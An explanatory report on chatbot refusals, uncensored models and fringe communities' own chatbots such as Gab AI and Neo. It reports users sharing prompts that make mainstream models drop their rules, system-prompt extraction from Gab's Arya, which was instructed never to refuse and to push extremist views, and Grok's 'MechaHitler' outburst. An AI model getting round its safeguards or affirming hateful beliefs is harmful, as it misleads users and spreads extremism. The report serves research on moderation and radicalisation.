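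In May 2025 the hosting site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on AI image models made to generate pictures of real people. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. 404 Media reported that users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The founders of thedonald.win had made similar use of advance warning, but saving a model is easier than moving a forum because a copied model works exactly as before, even if no other users follow.

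If people mostly use the models that are easiest to install, takedowns could still reduce casual use by forcing them to search obscure sites. Takedowns would do little to stop a determined forum administrator, who needs to find only one copy.

A community-tuned model would be easier to remove from a public host than a popular uncensored one, because fewer people would have copied it. But the community could put the file on its own website or run the chatbot on its own server. Opponents would then have to pressure the companies that keep the website online, as they did with Kiwi Farms, and even if they fully succeeded, members who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

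Before releasing a model, developers can also filter its training data. Michigan Public describes early research in which removing material about biological weapons reduced how often the model gave harmful information. Filtering could work for dangerous knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop a community from teaching a model its beliefs, because the community supplies the training text itself.

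### Laws and licences

According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban affecting open AI in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Sokhansanj designed some of the test requests around EU and Chinese rules but not US ones, because the United States had no relevant federal regulations when the study was written in 2025.

China has stricter rules. Sokhansanj notes that its government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site. Yet Lin and colleagues found 1,670 of the uncensored models in their study there. They identified models by name and uploader, so they didn't show that the public could easily download every one, but the rules evidently hadn't kept the models off the site.

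Licences, the terms on which developers release their models, don't seem to be much of a barrier either. Lin and colleagues examined 98 uncensored models running behind web applications and found that 25 were being used commercially even though their licences prohibited it. A hobbyist forum that charges nothing wouldn't be breaking that term.

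## Do refusals make users switch to other models?

Users dislike refusals, but there is little evidence that an ordinary refusal makes many of them leave an assistant. The clearest early case of people leaving over restrictions was in 2021, when thousands of players of the text game AI Dungeon looked for a replacement. They were angry about both a filter and staff reading their private stories, and many signed up for a service built by a small team.

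### Votes on a comparison site

Much of the evidence comes from Arena (also known as Chatbot Arena or LMArena), a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, where a model cites safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, where it lacks something like live data. The classifier also identified answers that came with a disclaimer.

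| Type of answer | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Voters seemed to mind being told "I won't" more than "I can't". They were much more forgiving of a model that added a warning and then did what they asked.

About 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for refusals of unflagged prompts. Refusals of hateful prompts won 17% of the time, but there were only 41 of them.

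### From votes to market shares

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, a London School of Economics study, used Arena votes to estimate how refusals affect competition between models. They fitted a discrete choice model, which assumes that people pick whichever option is worth most to them and works backwards from the choices to the values. A simple version looks like this:

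Uᵢⱼ = qⱼ − c·rᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Uᵢⱼ is what model j's answer is worth to user i. qⱼ is the model's usual quality, rᵢⱼ is 1 if it refuses and 0 if it answers, c is the cost of a refusal to the user, and εᵢⱼ is everything else about that user's taste. Under a standard assumption about ε, the chance that the user prefers model A to model B is:

P(A) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B))

V is the part of U without ε. Kireyev and Vitorino's own model also covers whether users write safe or risky prompts. Once the values are known, researchers can simulate a change to one model's refusal policy and recalculate every model's share.

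Kireyev and Vitorino find that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares, but refuse more often. This lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts. They conclude that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could make the market more concentrated in favour of proprietary models.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a proprietary model has a quality score of 1, an open model has a score of 0, and refusing a prompt lowers a model's score on that prompt by 3. When both answer, users prefer the proprietary model 73% of the time. When it refuses and the open model answers, that falls to 12%. If the proprietary model refuses 60% of risky prompts and the open model refuses none, users prefer the proprietary model on only 36% of risky prompts. If both refuse the same prompts, that share returns to 73%.

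The effect on the whole market depends on how common risky prompts are. If they are a tenth of the total, the proprietary model's overall share in this example falls from 73% to 69%. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, reported that 3% of requests were flagged, and at that rate the share would fall only to 72%. So a company could lose half of its risky prompts because of refusals with little effect on its business.

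Simulations of this kind can also go wrong when several models are alike, because the formula assumes that adding a third model doesn't change the odds between the first two. A second permissive open model would probably take more prompts from the first one than from a strict proprietary model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines where the assumption of fixed odds fails in Arena votes.

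### What a vote can't show

Voting against a refusal is easier than switching models. An Arena visitor already has the other model's answer on the screen, whereas someone ChatGPT refuses has to try another model to see what it would write. Switching may also mean giving up a subscription and a long chat history.

Arena also hides the models' names until after the vote, so habit and loyalty don't affect the votes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data reflect people's decisions both to use the site and to vote. People who enjoy comparing chatbots are probably more willing than most to try a new one.

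A model's share of prompts also differs from its share of users, because one person can use several models. A flat-earther can send one request to an uncensored model and the next to ChatGPT. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants, partly to learn how they divide tasks between services. If many people divide their requests this way, refusals could send many prompts to other models without any mainstream assistant losing a customer.

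People don't necessarily switch models even when it's easy. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used records from OpenRouter, a service that gives apps access to many models. Apps adopted improved models within weeks, but demand for existing models persisted even though switching seemed easy. Many of those apps were for programming or for chatting with characters, so ordinary users of an assistant may behave differently.

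### What people do after a real refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations to measure whether people sent another message after a refusal. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does, so a plain comparison would exaggerate the effect of refusals. For one model, Koala-13b, conversations were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only 3 points less likely when Kireyev compared similar prompts.

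The method relies on the fact that chatbots are partly random. The same model may refuse a prompt from one user and answer a nearly identical prompt from another, much as if someone had tossed a coin. Kireyev estimated:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Y(1) is whether the user would continue after a refusal, and Y(0) is whether the same user would continue after an answer. The average covers only conversations in which the model refused (T = 1). The estimates adjust for the prompt's content and for a moderation tool's rating of its risk.

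The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. A refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of these and had no clear effect in the other six. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points, compared with 13.4 for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version.

Some users kept trying. In one group using GPT-3.5, 78% of the messages people wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request, and 17% used tactics meant to get around the model's rules. Many others sent an empty message, which made the model produce a new reply and often got them the content it had just refused.

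Kireyev states that this measures people dropping out of a conversation, not leaving a service. Someone who rephrased the question in a new chat would count as having dropped out, as would someone who just stopped for the night. An answer also gives people something to follow up on, which a refusal often doesn't, so part of the gap may have little to do with annoyance. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers on research platforms, and all the conversations were in English.

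### The wording of a refusal

Users' reactions to a refusal vary greatly with how the chatbot declines. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 Americans a total of 3,840 chatbot responses. Each participant asked each of four chatbots two questions, after reading a motive for asking them. For example, a participant might ask how vaccines work, either for a medical student's assignment or for a speech falsely claiming that vaccines don't work.

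The researchers prepared five kinds of response. A direct refusal declines without explanation, an explained refusal gives a reason, and a redirection offers help with something related. Partial compliance discusses the topic in general terms and leaves out anything specific enough to act on, without saying so. Full compliance answers the question. Half of the participants received full answers when their motive was harmless and one of the other four responses when it was harmful. For the other half, this was reversed.

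Participants rated each response from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings, worked out from the published regression:

| Response | Satisfaction | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Partial compliance lowered willingness to use the chatbot again by 1.2 points, compared with 3.0 for a direct refusal. Giving a reason for a refusal also reduced the drop, but by much less.

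These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of refusing to write a flat-earth essay, because the questions all sounded innocent. One was about the benefits of a balanced diet, and most people would be irritated by a chatbot that flatly refused to discuss that.

Zheng and colleagues also report that participants with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals than those with a harmless one, but their figures seem to show the opposite. Their regression has separate terms for the motive, the type of response, and whether the two were mismatched. In this design the first two determine the third, so the individual coefficients mean little on their own. Combined, they imply that willingness to return after a direct refusal averaged about 2.2 with a harmless motive and 2.8 with a harmful one. This makes more sense, and it agrees with Pasch's finding that people tolerate a refusal slightly better when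 the request was plainly risky. However, participants only role-played their motives for a few minutes, and someone who really is an anti-vaccine speaker may react differently from someone pretending to be one.

A company that wants to keep restrictions without driving people away should replace flat refusals with partial answers wherever it can safely say something. For example, a model can explain in general how explosives work without giving a recipe. Judging by how Arena voters treated disclaimers, adding a note on the evidence to a flat-earth essay will probably annoy people much less than refusing to write it. The nine models the researchers tested seldom gave partial answers, and the systems developers use to score answers during training often ranked them last.

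Partial compliance as defined here is a little dishonest, though, because the model holds something back without telling the user. Participants rated it at least as transparent as a refusal with reasons, so many of them probably didn't notice. But each participant saw it only once. A forum member who gets vague answers every day will work out that the model is holding back, and may resent that more than an honest refusal. A model could instead give the general answer and say what it has left out, but the experiment didn't test that.

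### The revolt at AI Dungeon

In the game AI Dungeon, the player types what their character does and an AI model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched it in late 2019. According to Utah Business, it had over a million players within about six weeks. By 2021 it ran on GPT-3, a model that OpenAI supplied and could withdraw.

In early 2021, OpenAI and Latitude found that some AI Dungeon players were generating sexual stories about children. In *OpenAI and Filters*, an apology it published later, Latitude said it agreed with OpenAI's ban on such content but had to choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence in general. Latitude built its own and began testing it on 26 April without telling players.

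The filter worked badly. It flagged a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said it wouldn't let a mother in a story hug her children goodbye. Latitude also banned some players automatically, including people who had done nothing wrong. In some cases the model had written the offending passage, because its training data contained similar material.

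Players retaliated in the app stores, and the game's Google Play rating fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. So many complained on Discord that the volunteer moderators closed the game's Discord server for a while to get some sleep.

### Was it the filter or the reading?

The day after the test began, Latitude confirmed in a blog post that its staff reviewed stories the filter flagged. If a flag looked correct, they might also read the player's other stories. Many of these were private and sexual. A security researcher who had found a way into the game's data estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. The researcher published the flaw the same week, which made players more anxious.

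Some people were mainly angry about the filter. One player on Discord accepted a ban on underage content but objected to the "creeping nature of such censorship". Others cared more that their stories were being read. A player who had used the game to work through their own experience of childhood abuse told Vice that this was like "suddenly revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

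It's impossible to say how many players would have left over the filter alone, because they had about a day to react to it before they learned that Latitude was reading their stories. The end of the dispute doesn't separate the two causes either, because both grievances eased at about the same time. In August 2021, Latitude stopped reviewing stories by hand. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Latitude also began that month to send requests that tripped OpenAI's filter to its own models, which let players carry on, though more slowly.

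Anyone who studies people moving to models on their own computers will have the same problem, because the move gives people both fewer refusals and more privacy, whichever they wanted.

### How many players moved, and to what

Within days of the announcement, NovelAI, a rival still in development, had over 6,000 members on its Discord server. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an open model that volunteer researchers had released the month before. CoreWeave, which rented computers to NovelAI and was advertising the fact, reported that NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers after about three months.

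NovelAI's 40,000 users equal 4% of AI Dungeon's million players. Most of the million had probably stopped playing long before April 2021, so the share of active players who moved could be much higher. But some NovelAI users had never played AI Dungeon, and others must have kept using both, so the share could also be lower.

Players who moved accepted a much weaker model. The largest GPT-Neo had 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest GPT-3. A community's own model may therefore not need to be very good to attract people who can't get what they want elsewhere. This may hold at least for fiction, where a clumsy sentence does little harm and the player can ask for another.

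Another group turned to KoboldAI, a free program that volunteers wrote for running story-writing models at home or on borrowed computers. This was closer to what people fear, which is communities setting up their own models. But KoboldAI required a good graphics card and some patience, while NovelAI required only a web browser.

Latitude itself later changed its main AI supplier and rebuilt the game so that it no longer depended on a single supplier. A business that relies on someone else's model has a stronger reason to switch than any of its users, because one policy change can threaten its whole product.

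### Character.AI, Chub and Replika

Character.AI let people chat with characters that other users had written, and it blocked sexual content. Users complained about the filter for years. Some went to Chub, a site where people share character descriptions and use them with less restrictive models. Character.AI still attracted millions of users with its filter in place, so the complaints are a poor guide to how many people left.

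Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, its AI companion app, in February 2023, around the time that Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Some users wrote about the change as though a partner had died. The next month Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

Attachment like this can discourage switching. Another app might permit more, but it wouldn't be the same companion, and many Replika users wanted theirs back. People also move between these services for their own reasons. One man had already gone from Replika to AI Dungeon when Vice interviewed him in 2021, two years before Replika's restrictions.

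### A few builders and many users

In all of these cases, far more people used a substitute than built one. CoreWeave describes NovelAI's founders as a small group who had a working prototype within two days of joining forces. NovelAI's customers paid for a subscription. A character on Chub is a page of written instructions, so a user who makes one is using the persona option and hasn't trained a model.

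Pygmalion came closest to being a model trained by its own community. In early 2023 a group of volunteers, many of them frustrated with Character.AI's restrictions, fine-tuned an open model on role-play conversations, including chats that Character.AI users had saved and donated. But only a handful of people did the training, and most of the others donated some chats or just downloaded the model.

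One small team was enough for NovelAI too, though a large and angry audience gave the team customers and a reason to hurry.

### Why role-play is an imperfect guide

People who want sexual role-play and people who believe the Earth is flat both run into refusals. An uncensored model is usually enough for role-players, but not for flat-earthers who want a chatbot that agrees with them.

Role-players also lose more than flat-earthers when a service restricts them. If a third of the stories on AI Dungeon were sexually explicit, the restrictions threatened the main thing many players came for. A flat-earther may ask ChatGPT about the shape of the Earth once a month and use it for recipes, car repairs and tax forms the rest of the time, so one irritating answer is a weak reason to give it up. Flat-earthers can also read flat-earth material on a forum, but AI Dungeon players can't get an interactive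 story there.

Thousands of people will pay a monthly fee for a chatbot that flirts with them, which is enough to support a company. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that makers advertise far more uncensored models for adult role-play than for hateful speech. A flat-earth chatbot would probably have to rely on donations or someone's spare time.

Ideological communities are better placed in other respects. They often have leaders, a shared archive of texts and a forum where an announcement reaches everyone at once. Their leaders may also want a chatbot for recruiting or publicity.

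## Which fringe communities have already built their own chatbots?

Several fringe groups now have a chatbot that argues for their beliefs. In most known cases a single person or company made it, usually one that already had a website and an audience. It is often unclear whether the makers fine-tuned a model or only gave an existing model written instructions, and there are hardly any reliable figures on how many people use these chatbots.

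### 4chan

An outsider built the best-known model trained on a fringe community's posts. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning expert with a YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an open model on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for racism and conspiracy theories. He then let it post on the board without telling anyone. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports that Kilcher's ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts on /pol/ in that time.

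Many members mistook the bots for people, and some suspected that a government agent or a whole team was behind the posts. The bots were eventually exposed by their empty posts. They had learned from users who post pictures without text, but they couldn't post pictures. After Kilcher switched his bots off, members kept accusing one another of being bots.

The forum had no part in making GPT-4chan, which Kilcher regarded as a prank. He released it in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, so it can't have been a response to ChatGPT's refusals. Hugging Face cut off access after more than 1,000 downloads. Some of those will have come from researchers and curious viewers of his video, so the number of 4chan users who wanted the model could be much smaller.

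4chan users made chatbots themselves the following year. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download it. Siegel (2023), in *‘RedPilled AI’*, describes users sharing set-up guides and screenshots of bots that repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Two of the bots played caricatures of people the users disliked: a Black woman who fetishised white men, and "Antifa Patty", a vegan obsessed with TikTok who called most things racist. Users seem to have made these two more to mock people than to confirm anyone's beliefs.

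Siegel writes that users found ways around LLaMA's safety features within two weeks. The original LLaMA may have had few such features, because Meta hadn't trained it to act as an assistant or to refuse requests. A user could probably get bigoted text out of it just by writing a suitable opening. Siegel also notes that nobody yet knew what training the users had done. Some of them used Character.AI, where users can make a character by writing a description, without doing any training.

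GPT-4chan seems to have had few public successors. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, a hobbyist called v2ray says that for a long time after it there weren't any serious models fine-tuned on 4chan posts. v2ray then released two, one based on a Mistral model from January 2025, and left /pol/ out of the training data for both. v2ray thought 4chan was good training material and enjoyed getting instant replies from an imitation of the site.

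One hobbyist's impression doesn't rule out private models. Still, 4chan has technically skilled users and a huge public archive of its posts, so it would be an obvious place to find community-tuned models if refusals were a strong reason to fine-tune.

4chan users may not have needed to build their own chatbots, because they could already get better ones to comply with their requests. Graphika, a company that maps online networks, studied the forum's chatbot threads for *Character Flaws*, a report on harmful chatbot characters. The report describes users reselling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and swapping prompts that get those models to drop their rules. Most of this was for sexual role-play.

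### Gab AI

Gab comes closest to being a community that built its own chatbot because existing ones refused its requests. In January 2023 its founder, Andrew Torba, complained that every AI system he had tried was "skewed with a liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview" and called on fellow Christians to build an alternative with no hate-speech filters. *‘Based AI’*, Thalen's article for the Daily Dot, describes conservative anger in the same period at ChatGPT, which had declined to write a positive poem about Donald Trump and then wrote one about Joe Biden.

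Refusals were part of Torba's complaint, but he objected at least as much to the views he saw in the answers that mainstream models did give, so an uncensored model wouldn't have satisfied him.

Gab also had older grievances against tech companies. In 2018 a man who had posted threats on the site was accused of killing 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue. Silicon Republic's *Stripe and Paypal step away from far-right social network Gab* (2018) reports that Stripe and PayPal suspended Gab and the hosting provider Joyent withdrew. Gab called this "direct collusion between tech giants".

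Gab went on to build its own versions of many ordinary online services. The Forward lists a cloud service, an advertising system, a marketplace, a messaging app, a video site and a payment processor called GabPay, and puts Gab's audience at over five million users. Since Gab had already built alternatives to PayPal and YouTube, it would probably have wanted its own chatbot regardless of what ChatGPT would write about Trump.

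### What Gab told its chatbot to believe

Gab started with an image generator in early 2023 and launched its chatbots in January 2024. *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, a WIRED article by Gilbert, reports 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Trump and the Unabomber. When prompted to reveal its instructions, the default assistant, Arya, listed beliefs it was supposed to hold, among them that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged.

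In April 2024 a forum user called mozz posted what looked like the full instructions for Gab's chatbot, Arya. In them, Gab told Arya never to refuse a request, to present multiple viewpoints on any topic, and to give no warnings or disclaimers. Gab also told it what opinions to give on the Holocaust, vaccines, race and several other subjects. Chatbots sometimes invent instructions like these, and the posters were anonymous. But other users reported getting the same wording, and it closely matches what WIRED had published two months earlier.

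Gab therefore seems to have used the persona option, at least at first. Its left-wing characters also suggest this. One called "Far-Left Helen" told WIRED that Gab and Torba were part of a far-right extremist movement, which would be a little surprising if Gab had trained the underlying model on its own users' posts.

WIRED couldn't establish which model Gab was using. Arya's instructions said that it was not "a GPT-4 architecture", probably because it had been telling people that it was. Gab may have been renting a model from OpenAI, but many open models of the time also said they were GPT-4 because they had been trained on its answers.

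Gab may have fine-tuned Arya since then. The Foundation to Combat Antisemitism (FCAS), an advocacy group, states that the company trained the model on posts from Gab, but FCAS's *Gab AI* (2025) also says that no public information exists about how Gab trained it. Torba calls Arya "our own model", which could mean anything from a model that Gab fully trained to an existing one that it gave a name and a system prompt.

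Writing instructions was easier than training a custom model. A programmer in mozz's thread, who had written similar instructions for a game, said one person could write and refine them in a few hours, whereas a custom model would be prohibitively expensive. Training has become much cheaper since then.

### Who uses Gab AI?

In early 2024 Torba said that Gab AI was growing by 100,000 users a week. When WIRED asked for evidence, he replied that he was the company's CEO and had given them the figure. At the rate Torba claimed, Gab AI would have had as many users as Gab itself within a year.

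On 8 July 2025 Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The Intercept (2025) quotes a statement on Grok's account that xAI was working to remove the posts. Torba celebrated the outburst and promoted Gab AI as the model that would always behave this way. Four days later, Gab began inviting X users to tag its chatbot in a post and get a public reply.

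FCAS counted more than 92,000 posts tagging Gab AI over the next few weeks. The chatbot replied to 62% of them, posting over 56,000 replies. FCAS put total impressions at more than 9 million, or roughly 160 per reply, though an impression only means that a post appeared on someone's screen. About a quarter of Gab AI's posts were about antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, the topics that FCAS tracks.

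The same group counted 44 million posts tagging Grok since March. That is a longer period, but Grok was still getting many times more tags per week. FCAS also says those posts got 45 trillion impressions. That would be more than 5,000 for every person on Earth and is surely a mistake, so its other figures deserve some caution too.

The sequence seems to fit the prediction only partly. A mainstream chatbot started saying what some users wanted, its owner stopped it, and a fringe rival offered to continue, but these users stayed on X, where tagging Gab AI took no more effort than tagging Grok. One user even got the two chatbots to argue with each other. Some of the tags must also have come from opponents and curious people. The Antisemitism Research Center, in an analysis published by The Jerusalem Post (2025), still described Gab AI as a fringe tool, although it said Torba's claim of rising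 popularity might be partly true.

Gab AI is still running, but it has become a much more ordinary product. According to its listing in Apple's App Store, the app offers GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek alongside Arya, and automatically chooses a model for each request. A user could therefore get an answer from a model made by one of the companies that Torba set out to fight.

Some reviewers there do want what Torba promised. One likes Arya because it won't lecture, and another because it has "a moral Christian base". Others use the app to get feedback on fight scenes or to talk about a bereavement. App reviews are a poor sample, but the design of the app suggests that Gab found an ideological chatbot hard to sell by itself. People need help with emails and spreadsheets more often than an opinion on the 2020 election, and mainstream models are probably better at that work.

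### Neo and Enoch

Mike Adams owns Natural News, a website that promotes alternative medicine, opposition to vaccines and conspiracy theories. In December 2023 he announced a chatbot on health and nutrition that people could download and run offline, out of reach of censorship by technology and drug companies. In Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023), a surgeon who has criticised Adams for years wondered whether he would just relabel his old search tools. Adams did release a language model, Neo, in 2024 and has since added another called Enoch.

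Neo is the clearest known case of a model that people inside the movement tuned for their own side. Tangermann's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions* summarises a June 2025 investigation by the Australian news site Crikey, which reported that the training material included over 100,000 Natural News articles. That is far fewer than the millions of documents Adams had promised, but it is a lot for fine-tuning, and Adams started from open models that could already write fluently. The surgeon, who had thought even millions of documents too few for a chatbot, would have been right about a model trained from scratch.

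One of those open models was already uncensored, so Adams in effect followed the two stages Hartford recommends, starting with a model that doesn't refuse requests and then adding a group's own values. Some versions are small enough to run on a phone, so Natural News readers can use them anywhere and nobody can switch them off.

Adams gave censorship as his reason, and Facebook had banned him, but he gave a second reason in the same announcement. In about 2008 he had built a website that linked nutrients to diseases, and few people found it useful. He concluded that most people would rather ask a question in everyday language than dig through lists. That would be a good reason to build a chatbot even if ChatGPT already recommended herbal cures.

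The chatbot also added to a large existing business. *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) notes that by 2018 Adams had more than 50 linked websites, his own search engine and an alternative to Gmail. His critics say he makes money from supplements and survival supplies, which a friendly chatbot might help him sell.

It is unclear how many people use Neo. Even Adams may not know, because a downloaded model need not send usage data to its maker. Tangermann reported only that Neo's promotional videos had tens of thousands of views, and watching a video takes much less commitment than installing a model. Kremidas-Courtney writes that Neo was gaining traction on the video site Rumble and on Telegram, and was helping people write anti-vaccine petitions, but gives no figures. He also claims that material from Infowars is going into customised chatbots, but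 doesn't name one.

It is also unclear how well the training worked. An independent test could ask Neo and the open model it was built on the same few hundred health questions and compare their answers. If Neo recommended vaccines half the time, the training would have fallen short of its makers' goals, and there would be less reason to worry about the chatbot.

### 8kun and FuehrerLLM

8kun, the successor to 8chan, tried training a chatbot on the site's contents. In early 2024 only paying subscribers could use it. WIRED reported that a public list of its replies showed it was practically incoherent, and the site's owner, Jim Watkins, said it would need about a year of training. The early result is not surprising for a model trained on forum posts. Neo had the advantage of being trained on explanatory articles.

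FuehrerLLM, a project to build a model that promotes Nazism, is newer, and even less is known about it. Nearly all the public information comes from a February 2026 LinkedIn post by Sarah Womer, an analyst of online extremism. Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) summarises her findings. The project aims to recruit in the United States, Germany and Argentina, and its plans include a gaming environment and possibly funding through cryptocurrency. An account on X also claims to be automated by "FuehrerAI".

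Small Wars Journal interprets FuehrerLLM's cryptocurrency as preparation for deplatforming, since payment companies couldn't cut it off. That may be right, but a project with a shocking name and its own cryptocurrency could also exist mainly to make money. Its account says it is automated, but that doesn't show that anyone has trained a model, so for now FuehrerLLM is evidence only that somebody wants a Nazi chatbot.

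### Communities that built nothing

Many people with extreme views or harmful aims have used whatever chatbot was available. Graphika searched the characters active at the end of January 2025 on five popular services for making them, including Character.AI. No service had more than 50 hateful or violent extremist characters, out of tens or hundreds of thousands, but Graphika found over 10,000 characters that presented minors sexually.

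Graphika searched by keyword, and makers often misspell names to avoid moderators, so the true number of extremist characters is probably higher. But the few it found mostly weren't community projects. Those that repeated extremist ideas without any erotic purpose seemed to come from individuals acting alone. Many of the mass-shooter characters were for sexual role-play, with the murders as backstory.

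People who promote eating disorders online are a better example of a community adopting chatbots together. They had well-established networks before chatbots arrived, and members shared advice on X and Tumblr about making characters that would encourage them to eat less. Graphika sometimes describes these characters as "trained", but members mostly made them on existing services such as Character.AI, which takes a few minutes and no technical skill. Graphika's analysts also easily got similar language from leading general-purpose chatbots. Developers mean to restrict such requests, but the restrictions were weak enough that the community didn't need its own model.

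Conspiracy theorists similarly have long conversations with ChatGPT until it appears to confirm their beliefs, then post the transcripts as proof, according to Tangermann's summary of the Crikey investigation. A model of their own would be much less useful for this, because people would expect a flat-earth chatbot to say the Earth is flat, whereas a flat-earther can present ChatGPT's agreement as an admission from the other side.

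In reported cases, violent individuals have also mostly used chatbots rather than built them. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites research on at least five cases, in Singapore, Israel, Finland and two US states, in which lone extremists consulted AI chatbots before attacks. It doesn't describe any of them as building one.

As far as anyone knows, the pro-ISIS user who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI also did not train the model. Michigan Public attributes the account to the Counter Extremism Project, a campaigning nonprofit that monitors such chat rooms. The user may have been boasting, and the report doesn't name the model or say whether its answers were any good. If the claim is true, it is serious, but it shows the danger of uncensored models that strangers have already made. An attacker who wants technical help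 doesn't need a chatbot trained to share his theology.

### Did refusals cause any of these projects?

| Chatbot | Builder | Fine-tuned? | Stated reason | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Outside expert | Yes | A prank | Over 1,000 downloads |
| 4chan bots of 2023 | Forum users | Unclear | Unclear | Screenshots |
| Gab AI | Platform owner | Instructed at first, later unclear | Bias and filters in mainstream AI | 92,000 tags on X in a few weeks |
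| Neo | Media owner | Yes | Censorship of alternative medicine | Views of promotional videos |
| 8kun's chatbot | Site owner | Trained on the site's posts | None reported | Open only to subscribers |
| FuehrerLLM | Unknown | Unknown | Promoting Nazism | None |

Only Torba and Adams clearly said that they were responding to restrictions on mainstream services. They had a commercial motive to say so, since "the AI they don't want you to have" is an effective advertisement. Both had also fallen out with large technology companies years before ChatGPT existed, and both had a habit of building replacements. Refusals may have affected when they built their chatbots and how they sold them, but both men would probably have built one even if ChatGPT had refused fewer requests.

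Later events support the view that refusals weren't the main reason for these projects. In the tests by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, mainstream models accepted controversial requests far more often in the summer of 2025 than in early 2024. If refusals were the main reason, the projects' owners should have started to lose interest, but Gab was expanding onto X that same summer. This isn't conclusive, because a company that has spent money on a product tends to keep selling it, and people can hold a grievance after its cause is gone.

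Members played a small part. Gab lets users create characters, and 4chan users shared guides and screenshots, but there is no sign that many ordinary members trained a model. NovelAI's makers could respond to demand from users angry about AI Dungeon's filter, but these builders offered something new to an audience they already had, without waiting for such demand.

These cases are not a representative sample, however. Gab AI and Neo are well known because their owners advertised them, and FuehrerLLM because an analyst happened to find it. The table would miss a forum member who fine-tuned a model for 50 friends and never put it online. Such a person would have no business to promote and no history of feuds with PayPal, so refusals might matter more to them than they did to Torba or Adams. There could be more of these small projects as fine-tuning gets cheaper, and researchers who search public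 websites would find few of them.

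## How might a community's own chatbot change its members' beliefs?

No published study seems to have followed members of a fringe community while they used a model tuned on that community's views. The evidence is all indirect and comes from experiments in which ordinary people talked to chatbots that agreed with them or argued for something false, and from researchers who posed as extremists to see how chatbots would reply.

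These experiments suggest that a community's chatbot could make believers more certain and win over some undecided people. The effects are fairly large right after a conversation about the belief, but probably much smaller in everyday use, because most people rarely discuss politics or conspiracy theories with a chatbot.

### How chatbots reply to extreme views

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested Gab's default assistant, Arya, alongside nine mainstream chatbots. Analysts posed as users interested in antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. Some of these invented users were only curious, some were already convinced, and some wanted to act. The analysts collected 1,800 replies and scored the risk of each from 1 to 5.

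Of Arya's 180 replies, 162 were rated high-risk, compared with about one in 30 from the mainstream chatbots. Three-quarters of Arya's replies encouraged or escalated the user's views, often by adding conspiracy claims that the user hadn't mentioned. Arya pushed back in only a few replies, mostly about violence.

The mainstream chatbots clearly challenged the user in about 55% of their replies and affirmed the user's view without criticism in about 20%. Most of the worst performers were companion apps, which their makers design to be friendly. Replika, for example, affirmed the user's view in 42% of its replies, compared with 3% to 7% for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. Replies also got riskier as conversations went on, with the mainstream chatbots' average risk score rising from 1.6 to 2.1.

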